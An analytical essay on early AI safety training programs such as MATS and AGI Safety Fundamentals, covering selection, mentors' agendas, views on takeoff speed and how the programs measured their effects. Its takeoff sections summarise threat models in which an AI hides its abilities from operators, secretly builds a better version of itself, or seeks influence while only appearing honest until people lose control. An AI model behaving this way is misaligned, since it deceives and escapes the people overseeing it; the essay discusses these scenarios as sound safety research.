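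In the winter, Soares and Vivek Hebbar required applicants to attempt one of two problems. One was to test an existing alignment proposal against arguments from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. The other was to design an AI that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, assuming a computer with unlimited speed and memory. They considered both problems real research questions, and MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

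Questions like these filter people before a mentor reads any applications. Someone who thinks it's silly to reason about an infinitely fast computer will probably not spend days designing an AI for one, and someone who expects nothing useful from present-day language models will skip Gray's form. The mentors then chose from people who already found their kind of problem worth the effort. This doesn't mean the mentors required agreement. Soares and Hebbar asked for flaws in the arguments for doom, and in the published application to Gao, the applicant doubted that a penalty of this sort could work for *any* problem.

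### Rejecting the strong to avoid the weak

In the summer call, the organisers explained that they thought working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn alignment research, and that mentors' time was the scarcest resource. They concluded, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." They were willing to change the program to suit a mentor, and mentors could leave at any time. For the first few months, the organisers generally preferred fellows to work on the mentor's agenda, partly because a good fellow could be a useful research assistant.

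The organisers also believed that many capable people were held back by ordinary obstacles, such as having no contacts, no peers to discuss research with, no savings or little tolerance for risk. MATS could provide a mentor, a shared office and a stipend, but it couldn't easily provide ability, so it made some sense to select strictly for ability and be generous with the other support.

The preference for strictness matters less when good applicants outnumber places. A mentor with four places and ten plausible applicants will still admit four, since turning down one strong applicant makes room for another. Strictness matters more when a mentor would rather leave a place empty, which happened a year later. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023) reports that mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and that the mentor at 0% found no application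 that met their standards.

Such a system turns away more strong researchers when applications predict research ability poorly. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three later cohorts. Explaining 25% would mean a correlation of 0.5. If application quality and research ability both followed a bell curve with that correlation, a mentor who accepted the half of applicants with the best applications would turn away a third of those in the top half for research ability.

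The real loss may be smaller. Mentors could rate only the people they had admitted, who were probably more alike than the whole applicant pool, and this makes any predictor look weaker than it is. Nobody seems to have done the same comparison for the 2022 essays. Still, the organisers were right to say they risked rejecting strong applicants, and the risk was probably not small.

### Who the fellows were

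MATS doesn't appear to have published a separate breakdown of backgrounds for each of its first three cohorts. The closest source is a May 2023 statement, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It describes the median fellow as a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and reports that only 10% of fellows were undergraduates. In the comments, MATS added that about 10% were postdoctoral researchers and that it would like more of them.

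The summer 2023 cohort, which began the following month, provides a rough check. Utilistrutil and colleagues reported that only about 30% of its 60 fellows were students, with 10% in a master's program and 10% in a PhD program. By level of education, 37% had a bachelor's degree or less, 40% had or were working on a master's, and 23% had or were working on a PhD, which puts the median fellow in the master's group. So "median" seems about right for the fellows' level of education, but most of them had already left university. The earlier cohorts may have been different.

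MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety Slack workspaces, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. In May 2023 it acknowledged that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. For the summer 2023 cohort it tried to reach a wider audience through Twitter and the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, but as of that May few applicants had come that way.

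MATS regarded this narrow recruitment partly as a safeguard. Critics worried that programs like it would train people who then worked on making AI more capable. MATS replied that most of its fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway, that its stipends were well below what industry internships paid, and that its application questions would put off anyone who wasn't seriously interested in safety. In a 2024 survey reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one of the 72 alumni who responded reported working on AI capabilities, though more than half of the alumni from the first four cohorts didn't respond.

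MATS therefore valued research experience, as CHAI did, but like AI Safety Camp it mostly reached people who were already convinced.

### The mentors' agendas

The mentors pursued different research programs. The table below sorts the mentors named for each cohort by the work they were best known for when the cohort began, and by their selection questions where these are public. An agenda counts as agent foundations if it would still make sense for AI built in a quite unfamiliar way. Work that assumes machine learning goes under experiments if it depends mainly on testing trained models, and under theory if it depends mainly on reasoning about what training will produce. Research on cooperation and conflict among several agents has its own row.

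| Main research | Trial, late 2021 | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on trained models | – | Beth Barnes, Alex Gray | Beth Barnes, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Neel Nanda |
| Theory about machine learning systems | Evan Hubinger | Stuart Armstrong, Leo Gao, Evan Hubinger | Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner |
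| Agent foundations | – | John Wentworth | Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, John Wentworth |
| Several agents | – | – | Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 17 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Krakovna also did theoretical work, Gao also did experiments, and Ngo worked on governance and forecasting. The final list of winter mentors also differed slightly from the call, which did not name Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who mentored in that cohort.

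Four of the 17 winter mentors (24%) worked on agent foundations, and another six worked on theory about machine learning. Even if Ngo is not counted as a theorist, more than half of the mentors were. A newcomer who went from the Cambridge course to MATS that winter would have found MIRI's kind of research much more prominent at MATS than in the course syllabus.

Most mentors in these cohorts, including 11 of the 17 in the winter and five of the six named in the summer, worked on the assumption that advanced AI would come from something like machine learning. The cohorts were therefore not focused mainly on agent foundations, though they weren't purely prosaic either. Early MATS differed from the later program in its emphasis on theory in general, much of it about neural networks.

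Turner and Pope were developing "shard theory", the idea that training gives an AI many drives that become active in different situations, rather than one overall goal. Fellows working with Turner tested something close to this on a network trained to find its way through mazes. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the location of its goal, and they could partly control where it went by changing them. Another fellow, Marius Hobbhahn, who had been doing a PhD in machine learning, worked under Hubinger and published on interpretability.

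Other projects stayed theoretical. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and two colleagues, is among the papers MATS lists for the winter cohort. Treutlein had been Hubinger's fellow in the summer. The paper is about forecasts that affect what they predict, and a small invented example shows the problem. Suppose an expert announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and the announcement frightens depositors, so that the real probability becomes

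*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

The only accurate forecast is 50%, because then *q* is also 50%. Now suppose the expert pays a penalty equal to the squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.25, its maximum. Announcing 0% lowers the real probability to 20% and the penalty to 0.20. The expert therefore scores better with a forecast that is wrong by 20 percentage points, even though the rule rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect events. An AI trained only to make good predictions could have the same incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for questions with two possible outcomes, and a limit on how much the forecast can influence them, some scoring rules bring the forecast with the best expected score as close to accurate as one likes. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

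### Did letting mentors choose spread the risk?

The organisers said alignment had no agreed approach, and they wanted to support many agendas to "decorrelate failure", meaning that the failure of one shouldn't imply the failure of the rest.

The correlation matters because it lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that MATS backs five agendas, each with a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Now suppose all five assume that advanced AI will resemble today's machine learning, and that this is 50% likely. If it's true, each agenda has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it's false, none can succeed. Each agenda's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%. If all five always succeed or fail together, it is only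 10%.

By this standard the winter 2022–23 cohort was fairly well spread. If machine learning methods had failed, the research of all 11 mentors who relied on them would have suffered, but Kosoy's mathematical work might still have been useful.

Letting mentors choose their own fellows partly protected this variety. A committee applying one standard to everyone might have preferred people who could build a benchmark for Gray to people who could reason about Soares's infinite computer, or the reverse. With separate streams, each agenda had its own places, and applicants competed only with others who wanted to work on the same agenda.

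But the variety came from the choice of mentors, which the organisers controlled less than their theory implied. In summer 2022 they accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor, so the range of agendas depended on who applied. Many of the mentors came from the same small network as the other entry programs. Ngo had written the Cambridge syllabus; Krakovna, Armstrong and Evans had commented on projects at the first AI Safety Camp; and Nanda had been a CHAI intern in 2021. People who have read and argued with one another for years may share mistakes that are hard to see because their agendas differ.

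MATS tried to mix fellows with different mentors once they had arrived. It usually gave each mentor's fellows an office together but split them up in its housing and discussion groups, and some fellows changed mentors. It had less success teaching fellows a common curriculum. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows attended none of the four sessions of a general alignment course, and only about 15% attended all of them. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* suggests this was because many mentors set their own reading, and some told their fellows to give the general course a low priority. Because MATS was built around its mentors' wishes, it couldn't easily require fellows to attend.

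The mix of mentors also changed quickly. Of the four who worked on agent foundations in winter 2022–23, only Wentworth and Hebbar returned for summer 2023, and none of the four is on the final mentor list in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023). That list includes Erik Jenner, another member of CHAI's 2021 cohort. About a third of the final projects in summer 2023 involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and about a fifth involved interpretability. When a reader complained that this mix of projects neglected more speculative work, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment" and supported other agendas to hedge its bets. Kidd added that funders' preferences partly influenced which mentors it chose.

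By the following winter, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The organisers had originally wanted to avoid this kind of concentration. In response, they planned an advisory board to help choose mentors and a move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes how the new system worked for winter 2024–25. Twelve advisers rated 87 prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to add variety. Only six of the 38 accepted mentors (16%) were in its "agency" category, which covers agent foundations, cooperation among AIs, shard theory and ways for machines to learn people's values. By the same definition, ten of the 17 mentors (59%) in the winter 2022–23 call would have been in that category.

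The advisers' ratings don't explain much of that fall, because people in the agency category were also just 17% of those who *applied* to mentor. Either theorists had become a much smaller part of the field, or fewer of them thought MATS suited their work.

MATS later also took back some of the mentors' power to choose applicants. For summer 2026, it screened about 2,200 applicants centrally and let about 600 of them apply to particular streams. Language models did much of the grading. Mentors still ranked the applicants who passed this screening, but they no longer saw everyone who wanted to work with them.

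## Whether the programs favoured gradual progress over a sudden jump

A newcomer who took the Cambridge course and then joined MATS in 2022 probably spent most of that time on methods for aligning systems built much like today's. It is tempting to infer that the programs also taught people to expect gradual takeoff. The argument would go like this:

1. The programs taught prosaic methods as the normal way to do alignment research.
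2. People who work on prosaic methods expect gradual takeoff.
3. Therefore, the programs spread the expectation of gradual takeoff.

The conclusion follows only if newcomers who learn a method also adopt its users' forecasts. Even if they do, the effect could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of prosaic researchers and 40% of other alignment researchers expect gradual takeoff. A program that raised the share of its participants doing prosaic work from 60% to 80% would raise the share expecting gradual takeoff only from 58% to 64%. This assumes that participants who switched to prosaic work became as likely to expect gradual takeoff as other prosaic researchers.

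The premise about teaching fits AGI Safety Fundamentals best, since agent foundations took up at most a tenth of its technical core reading by late 2022. It is mostly true of MATS, although four of the 17 mentors that winter worked on agent foundations. It fits AI Safety Camp and CHAI less well. AI Safety Camp let its first participants choose their own topics, and one team chose decision theory. CHAI's interns mostly worked on machine learning, but CHAI's central idea, the assistance game, can be defined without specifying how to build the machine.

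### Research method and takeoff are separate questions

The premise that prosaic researchers expect gradual takeoff is partly true. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the MATS mentors who worked on agent foundations, later described the field as a spectrum between "Prosers" and "Poets". In her account, Prosers, including most people in companies' safety groups, tend to expect gradual takeoff and value experiments. Poets, including many people at MIRI, tend to expect fast takeoff and want to solve problems through theory before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counted herself among the Poets and thought few people fit either type completely.

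The two opinions go together because, if takeoff is gradual, researchers will have years to experiment on systems that closely resemble the most powerful ones. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, the last system they can safely test may be a poor guide to how the next one will behave.

But Christiano's original case for prosaic alignment didn't rely on gradual takeoff, so someone who expected a sudden jump could accept it. He argued that the work would matter most if powerful AI came soon, and guessed that an hour of it was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He also listed surprisingly rapid progress among the things that would make prosaic AGI more dangerous.

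The table groups people by which kind of takeoff they think is more likely and by whether they try to align systems built with something like current machine learning.

| | Gradual takeoff more likely | Discontinuous takeoff more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on prosaic alignment** | Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah | |
| **Takes another approach** | Robin Hanson (debatable) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy (leaning) |

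*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, who favoured the gradual view, still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, thought slow takeoff was much more likely than fast. He was also more confident than MIRI that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up.

Hanson, an economist, argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky before Christiano did, but he expected the change to come from uploaded human brains. His place in the table is debatable because he is not an alignment researcher and because he forecast a new mode of growth in which the economy doubles every few weeks. If the economy switched to that mode within a year or two, the takeoff could count as fast under Christiano's doubling test. Hanson was a gradualist mainly in that he denied one AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

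Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, but his reasons don't depend on AI being built in an unfamiliar way. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he described a possible jump that begins with ordinary machine learning. A company uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then applies that AI's successor to itself. The results are exciting, so the staff give the successor ten times the computing power. It becomes much more general, works out that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only an example.

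He also explained how steady progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to wait until it was very sure of concealing everything, because they would probably catch it if it acted sooner. The improvement from 95% to 100% might be small and gradual, but the operators would see good behaviour followed by catastrophe.

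Soares, also of MIRI, expects some AI to begin generalising far beyond its training, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.

Kosoy's position is more tentative. She considers a fairly fast takeoff plausible, partly because she thinks today's AI lacks several properties that people have, and that each will take a real discovery to achieve. She also adapted a model of Christiano's, in which AI progress follows a hyperbola, the curve that results when growth is proportional to the *square* of the current level:

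d*y*/d*t* = *y*²/*k*, which has the solution *y* = *k*/(*T* − *t*).

The curve is smooth but becomes infinite at time *T*. Kosoy proposed taking the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself.

As an invented example, with *t* in years, let the ordinary curve be 20/(20 − *t*) and the self-improvement curve be 2/(11 − *t*). The first starts at 1 and the second at 0.18, and both reach 2 at *t* = 10. When they cross, growth rises from 0.2 a year to 2 a year, and the date at which progress becomes infinite moves from *t* = 20 to *t* = 11. If *y* were world output, its first one-year doubling would begin at about *t* = 9.5, after growth of just 38% over the previous four years. By Christiano's test this would be a fast takeoff, even though *y* never jumps.

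### The empty cell

We found no clear example of a prosaic alignment researcher who thinks a discontinuous takeoff is more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put hard takeoff at 70% in a discussion with Christiano, comes closest, but he was known for forecasting rather than for work on alignment methods. This gives some support to the premise that prosaic researchers expect gradual takeoff, but the support is limited because the table includes only people who wrote or talked about takeoff, and many prosaic researchers never did.

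Ngo, who designed the Cambridge course, did not fully side with either Christiano or those who expected a sudden jump. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he criticised Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee comparison, but he called the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in the MATS trial, thought the speed of takeoff mattered less than people supposed. He argued in an interview that it mattered more whether the world's advanced AIs would be similar to one another. He expected training a powerful AI to cost far more than running it, so most people would use an existing system, and a government that distrusted its rival's system would copy the design. If one country had spent 1% of its GDP on a design that worked, another would be unlikely to spend as much testing a different one. Systems trained in nearly the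 same way would then be aligned, or misaligned, to nearly the same degree.

If Hubinger is right, the first powerful AI has to be aligned whether or not others soon join it. It may be the only system that matters after a sudden jump, while the many systems built during a gradual takeoff will share its flaws. The interviewer objected that a rival might copy the AI but leave out the part that kept it safe. Hubinger replied that the two might be hard to separate, and that nearly everyone wants an AI that does what they ask. This reply is more convincing about governments' intentions than about their competence, since a hurried copy might be faulty. Still, a prosaic alignment researcher like Hubinger can regard takeoff speed as secondary.

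### What the Cambridge course assigned on takeoff

AGI Safety Fundamentals is the only one of the four programs with a fixed syllabus that covered takeoff. The subject came up mainly in week 3, on threat models and types of solutions. These were the core readings:

| Core reading, week 3 | Late 2021 (minutes) | Late 2022 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Salamon on the intelligence explosion | 15 | 15 |
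| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | 20 | 20 |
| Christiano on the range of approaches to alignment | 30 | 35 |
| Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment | 45 | – |
| Steinhardt on strange failures in machine learning | – | 15 |
| Ngo on controlling AGI | – | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 100 |

Participants read six pages of a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and Salamon start from the advantages of software over brains. An AI can use more hardware than fits in a skull, send signals faster than nerves do, copy itself and edit its own code. Greater intelligence is also useful for nearly any goal, so an AI that could start the explosion Good described would have a reason to do so.

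The philosopher Thorstad (2024) later argued that this kind of reasoning relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find, so a more intelligent researcher may still progress more slowly.

By contrast, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two alternatives to the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Christiano thinks things will probably not go wrong in that way.

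He calls one of them "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as lowering the number of reported crimes, and much worse at the goals they care about, such as preventing crime. As AI takes over more decisions, the gap widens. The police create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them feel that their money is changing the world. People patch the worst problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

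The other possibility is "going out with a bang". Training selects, from a huge number of ways of behaving, those that perform well. An AI that seeks influence will perform well because doing so gains it more influence. If people favour systems that seem honest, they may only teach such an AI to seem honest. Influence-seeking systems could behave usefully for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some could fail and cause others to fail, until people can no longer recover control.

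In this second story, takeoff is gradual but the catastrophe is sudden, so newcomers reading it would not simply learn to expect plenty of warning. Christiano thinks society may get no medium-sized warnings at all if it deals well with the small ones. In a faster takeoff, he says, AI would be less widely used when things went wrong and events would look more like the stereotype, but the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

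Readers could easily miss that qualification. One commenter worried that people would remember a vivid story about a single risk as the main or only thing to fear. Another complained that a journalist had taken the scenarios to exclude robot armies seizing control, though Christiano had not meant to exclude that. Both comments were about the essay rather than the course, but the danger of misreading seems greater when a whole class reads the essay in the same week.

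Ngo changed how he presented the two texts, and if anything the change made the intelligence explosion more prominent. In late 2021 he introduced Christiano's scenarios as the threat models, and the explosion as a reason people might be unable to prevent them. A year later he listed Muehlhauser and Salamon first, called the explosion a threat model in its own right, and described Christiano's scenarios as ways a catastrophe could happen before an explosion.

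A section of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, added to the core readings in 2022, deals directly with takeoff. Ngo thought there was a strong argument that AI progress would eventually become much faster, because AIs would do most of the research. He was much less sure when this would happen, and he gave three arguments against a sudden jump. Many competing researchers will be trying to make AI more general, so they are unlikely to leave an easy and enormous improvement undiscovered. Computing power also grows fairly steadily, and technologies have usually improved continuously.

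### What the course left optional

In 2022, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, the standard argument for gradual takeoff, was only a further reading, as were *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* and Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. The first two would have taken another 75 minutes to read, nearly as long as the week's core reading, so few participants can have read both.

The program made its best argument for gradual takeoff optional and required everyone to read six pages arguing for an intelligence explosion, so it probably wasn't trying to persuade people of gradual takeoff. But the required pages don't exactly argue for a discontinuous takeoff, since a person can believe in an intelligence explosion and expect years of transformative AI beforehand. In a note on *Takeoff speeds*, Ngo wrote that "there is less distance between these positions than there may seem", because Christiano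 also expected self-improving AI to cause incredibly rapid growth eventually.

Later work has made this combination more familiar. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers what to do if AI produces a century of technological progress in a few years, which wouldn't require a sudden jump.

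Ngo's other notes have the same emphasis. Although Hanson and David Roodman disagree about what past growth implies, he recommended a text by each because both suggest that growth could accelerate far more than most people expect. He seems to have wanted participants to take seriously the idea that AI progress would become extremely fast. He put less effort into settling whether the acceleration would be smooth.

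Week 1 supports this interpretation. The 2022 syllabus added a short core text in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued that larger systems often show new behaviour that is hard to predict from smaller ones. His argument fits the prosaic framework because it concerns surprises within machine learning. The longest reading that week estimated when AI would have enough computing power to match the brain, which is a question about timing rather than takeoff. Ngo asked groups not to spend too long on it, because most of the course didn't depend on when AGI would arrive.

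The course still arguably leaned towards gradual takeoff. Christiano wrote 50 of the 110 minutes of core reading for week 3 in 2021, and 55 of the 100 in 2022. His is the only detailed story of a catastrophe in those readings, and he begins it by calling a sudden takeover a stereotype. From week 4 the course covered solutions, nearly all of which assumed current machine learning. Many also fit best with a series of improving systems. Iterated amplification, for instance, trains each AI with help from the one before. Participants spent several weeks on these methods, which seem more promising if there is time to test them, compared with 15 minutes on the intelligence explosion.

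The discussion prompt about whether the deep learning assumption was reasonable did little to correct this. It was one of three prompts for that week, and Ngo told participants they needn't think about prompts in advance. It was also on a different subject, so a group could decide that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI without discussing whether AI might jump along the way.

Overall, the course's emphasis leaned mildly toward gradual progress. The methods don't require gradual takeoff, since a company could run ten rounds of amplification in a month while the world economy hardly changed. Participants who did only the required work still read an argument for an explosion. The course took a much firmer position on how people would build AI than on how suddenly AI would improve.

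Some people close to the course clearly knew both sides of the debate. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the debate written for a competition in Berkeley, explains Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views at length and thanks two of the Cambridge organisers, Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi. But people who enter such competitions are unusually keen, so this is weak evidence about the typical participant.

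### Mentors, interns and camp teams

There is much less evidence about the other programs. Of the 17 mentors in MATS's winter 2022–23 call, Soares expected a sudden jump and Kosoy took the possibility seriously, while Hubinger's and Ngo's views were hard to classify. So at least some MATS fellows worked closely with people who doubted that progress would be gradual. Four mentors are too few to show what the other 13 believed, and mentors who write about takeoff may have stronger opinions than those who don't.

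At CHAI, at least one doctoral student, Shah, clearly expected gradual progress. Doctoral students mentored many of the interns, so some may have heard his view, but it doesn't show what the centre as a whole thought. Nothing about the interns' own projects suggests that takeoff came up often.

AI Safety Camp's best contribution to the subject was a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett developed from work at the camp and at a summer fellowship in Oxford. They wanted to learn which accounts of catastrophe seemed plausible to researchers, which suggests that the three of them, at least, didn't think the question was settled.

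### What surveys of researchers found

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, including staff at organisations such as CHAI and MIRI and some who worked independently. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause. Seventy-five replied (56%).

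| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Christiano's "bang" |
| Easily measured goals | Christiano's "whimper" |
| War | AI makes a war between people far more destructive |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe |
| Other | Anything else |

The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers varied a great deal. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

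The result most relevant to takeoff is that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned against reading this as a move towards gradual takeoff. Respondents may have come to think that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first.

Suppose, for example, that in 2015 a researcher gives the "Superintelligence" scenario a 2% chance of happening and all other AI catastrophes together another 2%. If a catastrophe occurs, there is a 50% chance that it is the "Superintelligence" scenario. By 2020 the researcher has read about influence-seeking systems and AI-driven wars, and now gives the other catastrophes 8%. That chance falls to 20%, even though the researcher still gives the "Superintelligence" scenario 2% and hasn't changed their mind about takeoff. This explanation is quite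 plausible because most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The scenario also combined a single AI, hostile goals and a rapid rise to power, so someone who came to expect several competing AIs would give a lower answer even if they still expected a sudden jump. Clarke and colleagues published no breakdown by organisation, so the survey can't show whether CHAI's researchers differed from MIRI's.

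The 2020 question-and-answer thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* provides more direct evidence. In it, Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was fairly confident that average belief in discontinuous progress had fallen over the previous three years. He doubted that new evidence could fully explain this, because people could have published many of the arguments for continuous progress more than a decade earlier. This is one well-placed person's impression, but if it is right, the move towards gradual takeoff was under way before the Cambridge course or MATS existed.

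Later surveys don't provide the missing evidence. When asked about similar work, Clarke pointed to surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022. These covered the overall chance of very bad outcomes but not, in any detail, how a catastrophe would happen. They also sampled AI researchers in general, most of whom had never attended a safety program.

None of the four programs appears to have published a count of its participants' views on takeoff, and the Cambridge organisers' feedback form from summer 2021 apparently produced nothing on the subject. Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff was already available, so organisers could have asked applicants how likely they thought such a takeoff was, and asked again at the end of the program.

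The answers would have revealed a large difference between participants and other people, but probably not a small one. To reliably detect a gap of six percentage points, such as the one between 58% and 64%, a survey would need about 1,000 people in each group. The Cambridge course, by far the largest of the four programs, admitted 168 people that summer.

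## Whether selection or teaching shaped the graduates

More is known about participants' later careers than about their views on takeoff. The Cambridge course also asked participants whether AI risk worried them more or less than before, and their answers can at least suggest how much the programs changed people.

Comparing graduates with everyone else would exaggerate a program's effect. Suppose a course scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits those above 60. Without the course, an applicant's percentage chance of entering AI safety is half their score, and taking the course adds 5 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, admitted applicants average 80, so 45% of them enter the field. Rejected applicants average 30, so 15% of them do. The course caused only 5 points of this 30-point gap.

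Applicants who scored 59 and 61 would have had nearly the same prospects without the course. About 30% of those just below the admission cutoff end up in the field, compared with about 35% of those just above it, and that difference of about five percentage points is close to the course's real effect.

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, recommends it after auditing 17 programs, including AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact and MATS but not CHAI. None of the 17 had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. What they did have was mostly before-and-after measures, some of them weak:

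| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, fourth to sixth camps | Publications | Publications |
| CHAI internship | None known | None known |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | Likelihood of a safety career, as recalled at the end | Likelihood of a safety career |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | Work and career plans, from the application | Work, from online profiles and a survey |
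| MATS, first four cohorts | None | Work, publications and alumni's opinions of the program's effect |

Near-miss comparisons would have been hard with the earliest cohorts. The first AI Safety Camp, for instance, turned away only seven people. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect like the one in the example would take about 1,400 applicants on each side of the admission cutoff, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programs.

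In the discussion of the audit, a reader proposed that MATS fill one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants wouldn't require mentors to accept anyone, and that time to a first job is easy to measure. That seems right, though such a study would show the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who had worked on another program objected that that program existed mostly for its best three participants, but Thomas-Walters thought those were the people most likely to succeed without it.

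### Concern and career plans in 2021

On average, the 83 participants who returned the feedback form in 2021 put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68.0% and recalled that it had been 57.5% before the course. The organisers asked both questions at the end because applicants might exaggerate their commitment. This was sensible, but it relied on memory, and people who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how keen they were when they started.

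Even taken at face value, the rise of 10.5 points is small compared with the starting figure. On average, these people already thought a safety career more likely than not before the course, so the selection effect was very large. The course also put some people off. One participant, who had been considering AI safety on and off for five years, became much more certain that it was the wrong career.

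Of the respondents, 42% had become more concerned about AI risk, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Some of those who had become more concerned now understood more threat models, saw few concrete routes to safety, or had realised how few people worked on the problem. Those who were less concerned generally felt they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

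About half the participants didn't answer, however. If 35 of the 83 respondents became more concerned and none of the other 85 participants did, the share for the whole course is

35 / 168 = 21%.

If all 85 did, it is

(35 + 85) / 168 = 71%.

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who didn't reply, which here is 51%. For participants who became *less* concerned, the range is 2% to 53%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey can't establish that the course made more people worried than reassured.

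Either extreme would be surprising. About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Suppose all the respondents were among them, the other 37 regular attendees reacted as the respondents did, and the remaining 48 participants didn't change their minds. About 30% of the course would then have become more concerned. The average rise in the career-plan estimates would shrink to about 5 points if the nonrespondents' estimates stayed the same, and would disappear if they fell by about 10 points.

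The most direct sign that the course changed anyone's view of *research* is a comment from one participant, who wrote that without it they probably wouldn't have taken AI safety seriously or come to see the importance of OpenAI's style of safety research as opposed to MIRI's. One would expect this effect from a syllabus with so much prosaic alignment in it. Another participant had dismissed worries about deceptive AI as fancy words for the familiar problem of a system meeting data unlike its training data, but now thought the worries had some merit. A third had become less confident that aligning one AI with one person would be enough. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so the comments show that such changes happened but not how often.

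In *Reflections on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course?*, a thread Clifford started, two later participants show why even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. One had become much more motivated to work on AI during the course, but found it hard to separate the course's influence from that of recent events. The other had hoped for more arguments for and against AI being an existential risk, found few, and hadn't changed their mind much.

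### Who was working on AI safety after the 2022 course

For the 2022 course, BlueDot Impact counted how many people worked on AI safety rather than how many intended to. Only 5% of the 342 people it admitted were doing so at the time. Two years later it counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time, which it gives as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

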